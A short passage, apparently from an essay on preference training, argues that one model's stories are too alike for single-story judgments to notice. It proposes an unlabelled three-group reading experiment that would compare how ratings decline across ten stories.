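The biggest gap in the case for preference training is that a model's stories are too alike, which someone who reads only one can't notice. The effect on readers would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give one group ten stories by one model, a second group ten stories by ten different writers, and a third group ten stories by one writer, all without labels, and ask for a rating after each story. If the first two groups' ratings start out similar but the model's fall faster, sameness is making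 the stories less enjoyable in a way that asking readers for a single choice doesn't detect.
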